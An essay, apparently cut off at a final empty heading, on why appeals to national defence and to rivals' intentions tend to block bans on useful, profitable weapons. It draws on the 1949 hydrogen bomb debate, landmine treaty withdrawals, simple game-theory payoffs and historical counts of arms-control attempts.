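# Why national defence arguments tend to block bans on militarily valuable, profitable technologies

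## What does the claim say, and what counts as a ban?

Governments have long tried to outlaw particular weapons. Prohibitions on poison go back to antiquity. In 1868 a group of states renounced exploding bullets. The Hague Declarations of 1899 banned expanding bullets, gas-filled projectiles and bombs dropped from balloons, and treaties of 1997 and 2008 outlawed antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions (bombs or shells that scatter smaller ones). States have followed some of these rules fairly well, but broke others in the next big war. Such agreements are rare. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of the historical record from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that states mostly compete in military technology without any written or tacit agreement to restrain them.

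One explanation for the rarity is that it is hard to ban a technology that armed forces want and firms profit from, because someone can always say that giving it up would leave the country exposed. In 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes the speaker of Lithuania's parliament, Saulius Skvernelis, as saying in support of the move that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". He could make this argument without denying that mines maim civilians, because it depended only on Russia not having accepted the same limit. Russia had never joined the treaty.

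People who argue this way may be sincere. The essay *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that states sometimes propose arms agreements to weaken a rival. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain used naval treaties to hold Japan to 60 percent of their own strength. A general who suspects that a proposed ban would favour the other side may therefore be right. The claim, however, is about whether the defence argument works, not whether it is sound, since a bad argument can still stop a treaty.

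### Four obstacles that often get run together

Military value is how much a technology adds to a state's ability to fight or deter, compared with the available alternatives. Scharre and Lamberth treat it as the most important influence on whether states want a ban, and they report that Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars who studied the same history, agree. Scharre and Lamberth's clearest example compares nuclear and chemical weapons. Most states have given up using gas, but the states that have nuclear weapons keep them, even though they cause far greater suffering, because nothing else gives the same advantage.

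Prior deployment is a separate factor: whether armed forces already own a technology and have built their plans around it. Watts found that widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate. Armed forces don't yet rely on a new weapon, and it has no officials inside the ministry who would fight to keep it. But nobody yet knows how useful a new weapon will be, and Scharre and Lamberth think this uncertainty can itself make states reluctant to give it up.

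Scharre and Lamberth's list of criteria has no separate entry for profit, though people often cite it. The political scientist Robert Jervis does consider it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argues that if pressure from a military-industrial complex (arms makers together with the officers and officials who buy from them) leads a state to value weapons for their own sake, even states content with the status quo will find it especially hard to cooperate. How much arms makers drive policy is disputed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes both positions. Critics hold that firms lobby for confrontation because it sells weapons, while their opponents answer that arms industries grow in response to existing quarrels. In either case, profit and military value don't always go together, since a firm can earn well from a weapon of little use and a state arsenal can make a very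 useful one without profit to shareholders.

The remaining obstacle is verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply. Verification does not have to involve inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provision, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because each navy could see what the others were building. A battleship in dry dock is hard to hide, but states can develop chemical and nuclear weapons in secret, so the treaties on those weapons provide for inspections. When compliance is hard to check, an agreement can fail even if every government would prefer that nobody had the weapon.

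It helps to keep the four apart because they need different remedies. A minister who says "we would need this even if they had none" is talking about military value, and the remedy is a substitute. Inspectors would not help that minister, but they might well satisfy a colleague whose only worry is that the other side will cheat.

### Bans, limits, use rules and non-proliferation

A ban is a rule that forbids developing, making, holding or using a technology altogether. Three other sorts of agreement often go by the same name in newspapers:

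- A limit allows states to have the weapon but caps the number, as the Washington treaty did with battleships.
- A use rule lets states keep the weapon and forbids some ways of using it. Early twentieth-century rules on submarines and on bombing from the air were of this kind.
- A non-proliferation agreement tries to stop a technology from spreading to states that lack it. The main example is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

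The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade using poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it. It counts as a ban under the definition above because it ruled out use altogether, but it is narrower than the later Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers stockpiles. In Scharre and Lamberth's scheme, a ban prohibits a weapon but not the underlying technology, so a country that gives up landmines may still make explosives and fuses. Some proposals go further and would forbid the technology itself, including proposals to halt superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains that matter economically or strategically.

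Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have mostly outlasted rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances but not in others. They think this is because a rule like "no gas" is clearer than one about which ships a submarine may sink without warning. They even suggest that states might have controlled aircraft and submarines had they tried to ban them outright, though this is hard to test. The comparison between complete bans and partial rules may also be skewed, because states may agree to complete bans mainly on weapons they do not much value. If so, the low value of the weapons, rather than the completeness of the rules, could explain why the bans lasted.

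### The security dilemma and dual-use technology

Two ideas explain why a defence argument is so often available.

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When groups coexist with no authority above them, each has to gather power to protect itself. This makes the others feel less safe, so they do the same. Jervis wrote that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours.

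The choice of a family car is one good parallel from ordinary life. A heavier vehicle protects the people inside it and endangers whoever it hits, so each family that buys one for safety gives its neighbours a reason to do the same. The economist Michelle White, in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), estimated that drivers' switch from cars to light trucks prevented 1,400 crashes a year that would have killed people in the trucks, but added 3,700 that killed people in smaller vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists. However, the American road-safety body IIHS, in *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), found that among pickups already heavier than average, another 500 pounds lowered the driver's death rate by only about one per million registered vehicle years and raised the rate in the cars they hit by seven. Some weapons may also add little protection, so a defence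 argument needs evidence that the weapon would make its owner safer, beyond the fact that a rival has it.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A lorry, for example, can carry vegetables or soldiers. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a page of guidance from the Luxembourg government, gives the example of a computer or an electronic component that can end up in a missile. The European Union's list of such goods includes computers, lasers, sensors and navigation equipment, according to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*. The EU does not forbid these goods but requires exporters to obtain a licence. This requirement is a non-proliferation measure in the sense given above.

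Dual use strengthens the defence argument in two ways. Civilian sales keep a technology profitable and improving whatever armies decide, and civilian uses make it harder to say what a ban would cover. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" in war to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, when the same railways and steamships served both trade and troops. They do not think dual use rules out a ban. In their account, the early rules on aircraft and submarines failed because of how those machines turned out to work in war. Submarines were easy to define, and the rules did not require anyone to restrict civilian engines.

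### Where a defence argument can stop a ban

A ban has to get through several stages, and an appeal to national defence can stop it or strip it of substance at any of them.

1. Proposal. A government may never offer to hold back. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, advocates held that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got it first, as Jervis recounts.
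2. Negotiation. Where a forum works by consensus, a handful of states can keep talks from starting. The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide in this way, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) names Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the states chiefly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations there on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control.
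3. Signature. States can simply stay out, as the United States and Russia have done with the mine ban.
4. Ratification. A state can join on conditions. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the 1925 gas protocol would cease to bind them if another nation broke it.
5. Exemption. Negotiators can leave the useful part of a technology outside the rule: the ban on permanently blinding lasers permits "dazzlers", which blind people for a short while.
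6. Compliance. A state can sign and cheat, as Germany and Japan did with their arms-control commitments between the wars.
7. Withdrawal. A state can leave. Finland's exit from the mine ban took effect on 10 January 2026, on grounds of security, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026), and Poland followed on 20 February, the last of five states to go, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records.

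Getting past one stage may only move the difficulty to another. Campaigners for bans on mines and cluster munitions took their treaties outside the CCW, where no single state could veto them, but the states that objected then declined to sign. Something similar could yet happen with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it would be legally binding.

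Objections at the later stages leave a public record of reservations and withdrawals, but those at the first stage often leave none. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would follow if Britain, Russia or both built a line. He conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, but he still favoured building. Jervis notes that the writer did not mention the possibility that neither side might build. Any count of attempted bans will miss cases like this, where nobody proposed mutual restraint, so it will probably understate how often defence arguments prevail.

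### What would count against the claim

The strongest evidence against the claim would be a militarily useful, profitable technology that rivals gave up and did not take up again. Each part of that description needs careful definition.

"Useful" is the easiest word in the claim to misuse. If every ban that holds counts as proof that the weapon was not worth having, no evidence could disprove the claim. Evidence of a weapon's value has to come from something other than whether the ban held, such as what officers said about the weapon at the time or how it performed in battle. Scharre and Lamberth agree that most successful bans concern weapons that are not very effective, but they call it an oversimplification to say that no weapon with military value can be banned. Their main example is gas. Even the threat of it forces enemy troops to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and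 shoot, yet most states have refrained from using it. Part of the reason they give is fear of retaliation in kind. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that such restraint depends on keeping gas in stock.

The case must also involve rivals. Crootof argues that a treaty is hard to call a success if most of the world has ratified it but the weapon's makers and users have not. Profit has to be at stake too, or the case tests only half of the claim. A ban can fairly be said to have held if the main rivals went without the weapon during years when it would have helped them. Requiring perfect obedience would be unreasonable, since few arms agreements have had no violations.

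One counterexample would refute the claim that defence arguments always block bans. The claim here is only that they tend to, so refuting it would take several, from more than one period and more than one kind of weapon. States rarely agree to restrain any military technology, so a failed ban is weak evidence for the claim by itself. Supporters would need to show that the appeal to defence stopped the ban, and that it would not have failed anyway for lack of interest.

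## How does the argument that competitors will do it anyway work?

The speaker of Lithuania's parliament defended leaving the mine treaty by saying that the enemy had accepted no such limit. He was using the competitor argument that a state should not give up a technology its rivals will develop anyway. People usually state this argument in one sentence, but it depends on three premises.

1. The rival will develop the technology.
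2. Being without it while the rival has it is worse than both sides having it.
3. Our holding back will not change what the rival does.

If all three are true, we should go ahead. The rival will have the weapon whatever we do, and being the only side without it is worse than both sides having it.

The argument that competitors will do it anyway is an argument against unilateral restraint, where one state holds back whatever others do. It is not a reason to refuse a mutual ban, where each side holds back on condition that the other does. Someone can accept every premise and still want a mutual ban, and should want one if both sides having the weapon is worse than neither having it. Anyone who uses the argument against a mutual ban has to add that the two sides could not reach a deal or could not trust one.

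A rival's having the laboratories and money to build something is little evidence of whether it would sign a treaty or keep one. The claim that it would not may well be true, but it needs its own evidence. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that today's great powers show little interest in deals partly because their leaders do not see failure to agree as harmful enough. Some people who use the argument do explain why rivals would not hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, describe critics of a moratorium on superintelligence who grant that states might be better off if all of them paused, but object that each would then have a reason to carry on.

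### The argument in numbers

Suppose two states each choose whether to arm or abstain. Each state gets 4 if both abstain and 2 if both arm. If only one arms, the state that abstains gets 0, and the state that arms gets a payoff that we at first set at 5. The table shows the payoffs for our state, and the rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Arming alone is worth 5 | Rival abstains | Rival arms |
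|---|---|---|
| We abstain | 4 | 0 |
| We arm | 5 | 2 |

Arming gets us 5 instead of 4 if the rival abstains, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival arms, so we do better by arming whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, which creates a prisoner's dilemma where both sides arm and get 2, though each would have got 4 if both had abstained.

Now let arming alone be worth only 3, perhaps because the weapon is expensive and the lead would not last.

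| Arming alone is worth 3 | Rival abstains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| We abstain | 4 | 0 |
| We arm | 3 | 2 |

We should still arm if the rival does. If the rival abstains, though, we would rather abstain as well, so the decision depends on how likely we think that is. Call the probability *p*. Abstaining is worth 4*p* on average. Arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + *p*. Abstaining is therefore better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when we think the rival more than two-thirds likely to abstain. This is a trust game. (The same sum for the prisoner's dilemma would require *p* to be greater than 2, which is impossible.)

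These calculations assume that our choice does not affect the rival's. If the rival copies what we do, we get 4 by abstaining and 2 by arming, whichever table applies.

A ban is harder to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma than in the trust game, where each side only needs enough reassurance about the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to sign and cheat, so the parties need a decent chance of catching a cheat. Suppose a cheating state gets 5 if it goes unnoticed, but 2 if it is caught in time, because the other side then arms too. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 4 from keeping the agreement if *d* is above one-third. A cautious government would want better odds than that, since it gets 0 whenever it fails to notice the other side's cheating.

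The value of 0 for abstaining alone also matters, since a state with other good weapons might not be so badly off without this one. If abstaining alone is worth 1, then in the trust game abstaining is better once the rival is more than half likely to abstain. If it is worth more than 2, being the only side without the weapon is no longer worse than both sides having it, and in the trust game abstaining is better whatever the rival does. Most of the American government's senior scientific advisers on nuclear weapons said something close to this about the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

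### The hydrogen bomb decision

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device. The United States had lost its monopoly, and a group of scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a far larger weapon, then called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, mainly deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body with five members, ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October one of its members, Lewis Strauss, called for an intensive effort to develop the Super. At his request, the commission put the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

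When the General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, its members gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years. They estimated that it would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs, but none of them would endorse a high-priority programme for it. The same report recommended more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and studies of how to expand production of bomb material, so the members were not asking the country to disarm. They objected to the Super because its power would be limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry, and because using it would mean deciding to kill vast numbers of civilians.

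Six of the eight members present, among them Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. In reply to the competitor argument, they wrote that if the Russians did succeed in building one, an American effort would not have deterred them. They also denied that the country would be much worse off without a Super, because if the Russians used theirs, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective. Their hope that American restraint would set an example was a weaker argument. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for expecting Moscow to follow the example.

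The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote a separate opinion. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, rather than simply renounce them. The pledge would not depend on inspectors, because the whole committee agreed that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that instruments could detect a test from outside the country that carried it out. American instruments had just picked up the Soviet atomic test. If someone broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

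Fermi accepted the competitor argument but still favoured a ban. He reluctantly concluded that America would have to develop the Super if the Soviets did (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*). In 1954 he told the hearing into Oppenheimer's security clearance that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

#### The case for building it

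Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, set out the opposing case as a numbered list of premises and conclusions. He argued that the weapon was probably feasible and within Soviet technical competence, that a government of atheists was unlikely to give it up on moral grounds, and that a Russian project begun some years earlier might be close to completion. If the United States alone renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could very easily become its only owner. Strauss limited his objection to renouncing the weapon "unilaterally", and said that American forces must have the most potent weapons available until disarmament was universal.

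Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a much longer brief, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He accused the scientists of contradicting themselves. He argued that if the Super could do no more than existing bombs, they had no reason to single it out for objection, and if it could do far more, its military role had to be decisive. He calculated that matching one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 atomic bombs.

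The scientists' position was less inconsistent than McMahon claimed. A bomb can be uniquely destructive and still add little if the enemy has few targets big enough for it, and McMahon himself reported the objection that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles. His better argument was that a few Supers dropped on industrial areas would free hundreds of atomic bombs for attacks on air and naval bases, so an attacker could, within hours or days, cripple the other side's ability to strike back.

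McMahon also argued against a mutual ban. Since 1946 the United States had insisted on strict international control of atomic energy, and he thought it absurd to settle now for "a mere paper pledge". He argued that the Soviet Union could secretly make the one atomic bomb needed to ignite a Super, and could produce the tritium (another heavy form of hydrogen) in dozens of small reactors. He conceded that the blast of a full test would probably be detected. But he saw little use in learning that the Soviet Union had nearly got the weapon if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up.

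#### Seven minutes

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. It told Truman in a memorandum, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not make the final decision itself. Truman appointed Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. Before they had finished, he read a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and decided that it made good sense. The paper's two main claims, which Bundy quotes, were that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that a unilateral American decision not to develop it would not prevent others from doing so.

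When the three advisers met Truman on 31 January 1950, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he replied that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. This account comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards, so the wording may not be exact. Many people outside government had come to the same view. Time quoted the Nobel prizewinning chemist Harold Urey, who was "very unhappy" to conclude that America should build the bomb but did not think it should deliberately lose the arms race.

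Truman asked what the Russians could do but, by this account, not whether they might agree not to do it. The idea had reached him, because the commission had attached its scientific advisers' report to its memorandum, and McMahon had raised a mutual pledge in his brief in order to reject it. Also on 31 January, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) told the public that the work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, so even the official announcement treated the decision as provisional. But Bundy found no sign that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their proposal, no staff study of it, and no evidence that Acheson ever examined it.

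Bundy gives several reasons for this. Secrecy kept the number of people involved small. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all worked on the control plan of 1946 and seen Moscow reject it. Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any looser plan would cause too much dissent inside the government to be ready in time. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between his two options, but that his advisers should have given him a third: a ban on thermonuclear tests, which each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory. The ban had to come before the first test, and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, urged the idea on Acheson in early 1952. Acheson would not try to change a plan with so much momentum behind it.

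### How the premises hold up

*Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, a 1996 history by the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov, confirms that the Soviet Union was going to try for a hydrogen bomb. It dates the first Soviet memo on the idea to September 1945, and a group of theorists was at work by June 1946. In June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision, the government ordered its bomb laboratory to study whether it could build a hydrogen bomb. That autumn Andrei Sakharov thought of the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

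A government can be wrong, however, about whether a rival is working on a weapon. Bundy points out that when Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb top priority in 1941, he acted on a mistaken fear of what Hitler was trying to do. The competitor argument seemed as strong in 1941 as it did in 1949, although the rival was really at work only in 1949.

American restraint would almost certainly not have ended the Soviet programme. Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. But the programme's pace did respond to American moves. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that a Soviet committee discussed speeding up the work within four days of Truman's directive, and that on 26 February 1950 the government ordered its scientists to build a device. The timing does not prove that the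 directive caused this, since the Soviet atomic test of 1949 had also freed people for the job.

The evidence from later years is stronger. After Mike, the first large American thermonuclear explosion in November 1952, the Soviet security chief Lavrenti Beria ordered the laboratory to spare no effort. After another American test in March 1954, Soviet scientists knew that an efficient design must exist. They found its principle within weeks and tested it on 22 November 1955.

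The claim that competitors will do it anyway can be true, but it leaves out when they will do it. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's most consistent advocate, wrote to Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, they could not prevent it, only delay it by some years (quoted in Galison and Bernstein). Teller thought this was a reason to go ahead. But a few years might have mattered. The physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a delay could have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and both took arms limits more seriously than their predecessors had. He put the chance that they would have stopped the bomb at well below 50%.

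The remaining premise is that the United States would have been worse off if only the Soviet Union had the Super than if both countries had it. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) tested this by working out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had built the bomb anyway.

- In August 1953 the Soviet Union would have exploded its layered bomb, as it really did. Goncharov gives the yield as about 400 kilotons. The United States would already have had an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, which it in fact tested in November 1952.
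- The Soviet test would have set off an American crash programme, with better computers than in 1950 and results from smaller fusion experiments. York thought it would have produced a true superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.
- In the worst case he considered plausible, the Soviet Union would have got there in November 1955, as it really did, and the two sides would have been roughly level. In the case he thought most likely, Soviet scientists would have lacked the spur of the Mike explosion and taken until 1957 or 1958.

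York added that a country needs several years to get from a first test to a useful number of weapons, and that the United States had more atomic bombs and more capacity to build new ones. Strauss had claimed that the United States would have been at Moscow's mercy. The Soviet Union took three years to match Mike, the first American thermonuclear test. Its own first thermonuclear test came less than a year after Mike, in 1953, but that bomb was not comparable.

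Goncharov's evidence fits York's view that American tests spurred Soviet work, although it also shows that Soviet scientists had begun looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before Mike. York's American dates are less secure because he assumes that American physicists would still have found the crucial idea on about the same schedule, which isn't certain. Bundy found York persuasive on the technology but not on the politics, because any president who had held back alone would have faced ruinous political attacks once the Soviet test came. I think the technical evidence on the whole favours York, but his case depends on how far ahead America was in ordinary atomic bombs. A state without that lead would have had much more reason to worry.

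### When the expectation helps to bring about the race

In the trust game, a state may arm solely because it expects the other to arm. Suppose each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will abstain. That is below the two-thirds needed to justify abstaining, so both arm, and each takes the other's decision as proof that it was right to arm. Neither finds out that the other would have preferred to abstain.

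Something like this happened between Washington and Moscow, at least in part. In 1948 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent papers on the American Super. Goncharov writes that Soviet leaders saw them as evidence of potentially major American advances, and the orders of June 1948 followed. The Americans were not close to building the weapon. According to York, their work on it had never had a very high priority and had produced no practical result. The papers described a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, and Soviet physicists later proved that their own version of this design could not work. Months before the Soviet government ordered anyone to build a device, Strauss told Truman that the Russians might be close to completing one.

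The evidence does not show that the whole race was a misunderstanding. In a trust game, each state would hold back if it were sure the other would, while in a prisoner's dilemma each prefers to arm whatever the other does. States may arm in either game, so their behaviour alone does not reveal which one they are in, and what American leaders said in 1949–50 supports both readings. Truman and Strauss said that America would need the hydrogen bomb only until there was general control or disarmament, and McMahon wanted to offer to give it up in return for an enforceable system. These are the preferences of a trust game. But Bundy also describes the American military that winter as convinced that it needed nuclear superiority and could get it, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Stalin's preferences are harder to know. A serious offer of a test ban might have revealed something about them,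 but neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

### "If we do not sell it, others will"

Exporters also use a version of the competitor argument, including in disputes about selling AI chips to China. A firm or government says that refusing to sell a weapon would achieve nothing because the buyer would go elsewhere. Truman's problem was that a state without the weapon might be in danger, whereas a seller who turns down an order loses money and perhaps some influence over the buyer. The seller's case therefore depends much more on the claim that refusal would change nothing.

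The claim that competitors will do it anyway is often only partly true. If a government wants 100 missiles and one supplier refuses, the others might deliver only 80, a year later and at a higher price. The refusal would then have prevented 20 missiles and delayed the rest. Refusing makes a difference unless someone else would deliver the same goods at the same time on the same terms.

Even if the seller really is replaceable, selling may still be wrong. In a well-known 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He objects to the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue it with more zeal. Someone who looks only at results will probably tell George to take it. Williams thought this left out something important, which is that George is responsible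 for his own actions in a way that he is not responsible for the other man's.

Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bowl, each has clearly robbed someone. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that we have to count such tiny harms as shares of the total.

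The bandits' excuse is that each contribution is too small to matter, which is slightly different from saying that someone else would have done it. But both excuses let everyone off for a harm that they cause together. If being replaceable were enough of an excuse by itself, a hired killer could excuse himself by saying that his client would have found somebody else. Those who judge by results reply that a refusal which changes nothing helps no victim, and that the seller could at least do some good with the money. They are right that being replaceable weakens one reason for refusing, the hope of preventing the harm, but there may be other reasons to refuse.

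The excuse also holds only for each seller individually, not for all of them together. If five countries make the missile, each can truthfully say that the other four would supply it, but the buyer can get missiles only because the five are willing to sell. An agreement among the five not to sell would make each country's claim false. It would have to include every country able to fill the order, because a single supplier outside it could sell the buyer everything it wanted.

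## Have bans on militarily useful weapons always failed?

States have reached a few agreements to give up a weapon together, and some of these agreements have survived wars. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for which weapons states will give up. All three treat military value as the most important factor, but some cases do not fit.

### Three sets of criteria

Sean Watts looks at six features of a weapon, which Scharre and Lamberth summarise:

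- Effectiveness. States resist rules on a weapon that reaches targets nothing else can reach, or that promises dominance.
- Novelty. Here the record is mixed. States tried early on to regulate bombing from the air, but resisted rules on submarines.
- Deployment. Weapons that armed forces have already built into their operations are hard to regulate.
- Medical compatibility. States tend to keep weapons whose wounds their hospitals already know how to treat.
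- Disruptiveness. Powerful states try to suppress weapons that could upset the existing order, though Watts thinks they rarely succeed.
- Notoriety. Public disgust, often with campaigners behind it, makes regulation easier.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, considers only bans, and counts one as successful if states have adopted it and it limits use of the weapon. She lists eight factors that affect success. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, or if nobody can use it without hitting soldiers and civilians alike. It is less likely to succeed if the weapon has proved useful, and even less likely if nothing else can do the same job. A ban also has a better chance if it is narrow and clear, and if an earlier treaty already covers the weapon. Public opinion has some influence, though she calls it far from decisive. The last factor is how many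 states join, and which ones.

Scharre and Lamberth group many of the same considerations under two headings, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a state's wish to stop its enemies using a weapon, weighed against its wish to keep the weapon for itself. Military value counts against a ban, and "perceived horribleness" counts in favour, which includes cruel wounds, harm to civilians, and threats to stability or to the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to take part. An agreement has the best chance when both are high, because states may badly want a rule that they turn out to be unable to keep.

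The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scharre and Lamberth built their test on the other two and thank Crootof for comments on a draft. All three also studied much the same history.

### Counting the attempts

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The list comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis, and it includes limits, rules on use and non-proliferation agreements as well as bans. Scharre and Lamberth's verdicts on these attempts add up as follows.

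| Outcome | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Some degree of success | 29 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived or collapsed | 4 |
| Held during the Cold War, then collapsed | 2 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Leaving out the agreements whose outcomes are unknown, about seven in ten had some success. That figure depends heavily on how success is defined. Scharre and Lamberth call an agreement successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if there were some violations. They do not ask for evidence that states would have behaved differently without it, so a ban on something states had little wish to do can count as a success. Four of the 29 successes kept weapons off the moon, out of Antarctica, off the seabed, or (in the case of weapons of mass destruction) out of space. Scharre and Lamberth say the moon and Antarctica bans worked only because weapons there had little military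 value and the rule was clear.

The successes are not independent cases. Six of them concern poison, gas or germs, and all six may stem from a single taboo more than 2,000 years old. Some of the ratings are also generous. The treaty on cluster munitions is rated generally successful, though Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, which never joined, kept using the weapons. The mine ban received the same rating in 2022, before five states left it.

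The six failures were the medieval ban on crossbows, the 1899 ban on gas shells, the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities, two attempts to control submarines, and the 1980 rules on landmines. Most of these were not complete bans. The rules on cities and mines, and one of the two on submarines, forbade only some uses, and the proposed ban on submarines never came into force. That leaves the bans on crossbows and gas shells, and the gas shell ban did not cover gas released by other means.

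The list does not record how useful each weapon was, so the tally cannot show whether bans on useful weapons fail more often than bans on useless ones. Individual cases are more informative.

### What a rival changes

Pope Urban II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097, and Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139. The nobility hated the crossbow because it let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, but they also hired crossbowmen. By the end of the twelfth century the weapon was widely used.

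Japan went without effective firearms for about 250 years. Its armies had carried tens of thousands of guns when they invaded Korea in 1592. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of the country in 1603, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city and paid them whether or not they made guns. In a country with half a million samurai, it bought only a few dozen large guns in even-numbered years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd-numbered years. Scharre and Lamberth give some weight to the samurai's attachment to swords, but they think politics decided the matter. Japan had weak neighbours, and the government had no serious enemies at home. When an American squadron arrived in 1853 with 64-pound guns, it faced coastal cannon that were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. Japan then rearmed, and by the end of the century it was a match for the European powers.

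Henry VIII of England also tried to keep guns from most of his subjects. In 1523 he forbade anyone with an income under £100 a year to own one. In 1543 he went to war with France and lifted the ban for every male aged 16 or over. The Tokugawa rulers had much the same aim as Henry, but they did not face a nearby enemy like France.

These were rules that rulers imposed on their own people, so they are weak evidence about agreements between rivals. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is stronger evidence against the claim that such bans always fail. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed more than 2,600 of them. The missiles were useful and already in service, and the two countries were each other's main enemy. The treaty lasted about three decades. It probably helped that both sides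 could still put missiles of similar range on ships, submarines and aircraft, so neither lost much that it could not replace.

The competitor argument had been weak while the only two competitors were both bound by the treaty, but it grew stronger as China, which was not, built up its missiles. From 2007 Russia complained that the treaty did not bind China, and American strategists came to worry about Chinese missiles too. Russia tested forbidden missiles, the United States formally accused it of cheating in 2014, and in 2019 the United States withdrew.

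### Submarines and bombers

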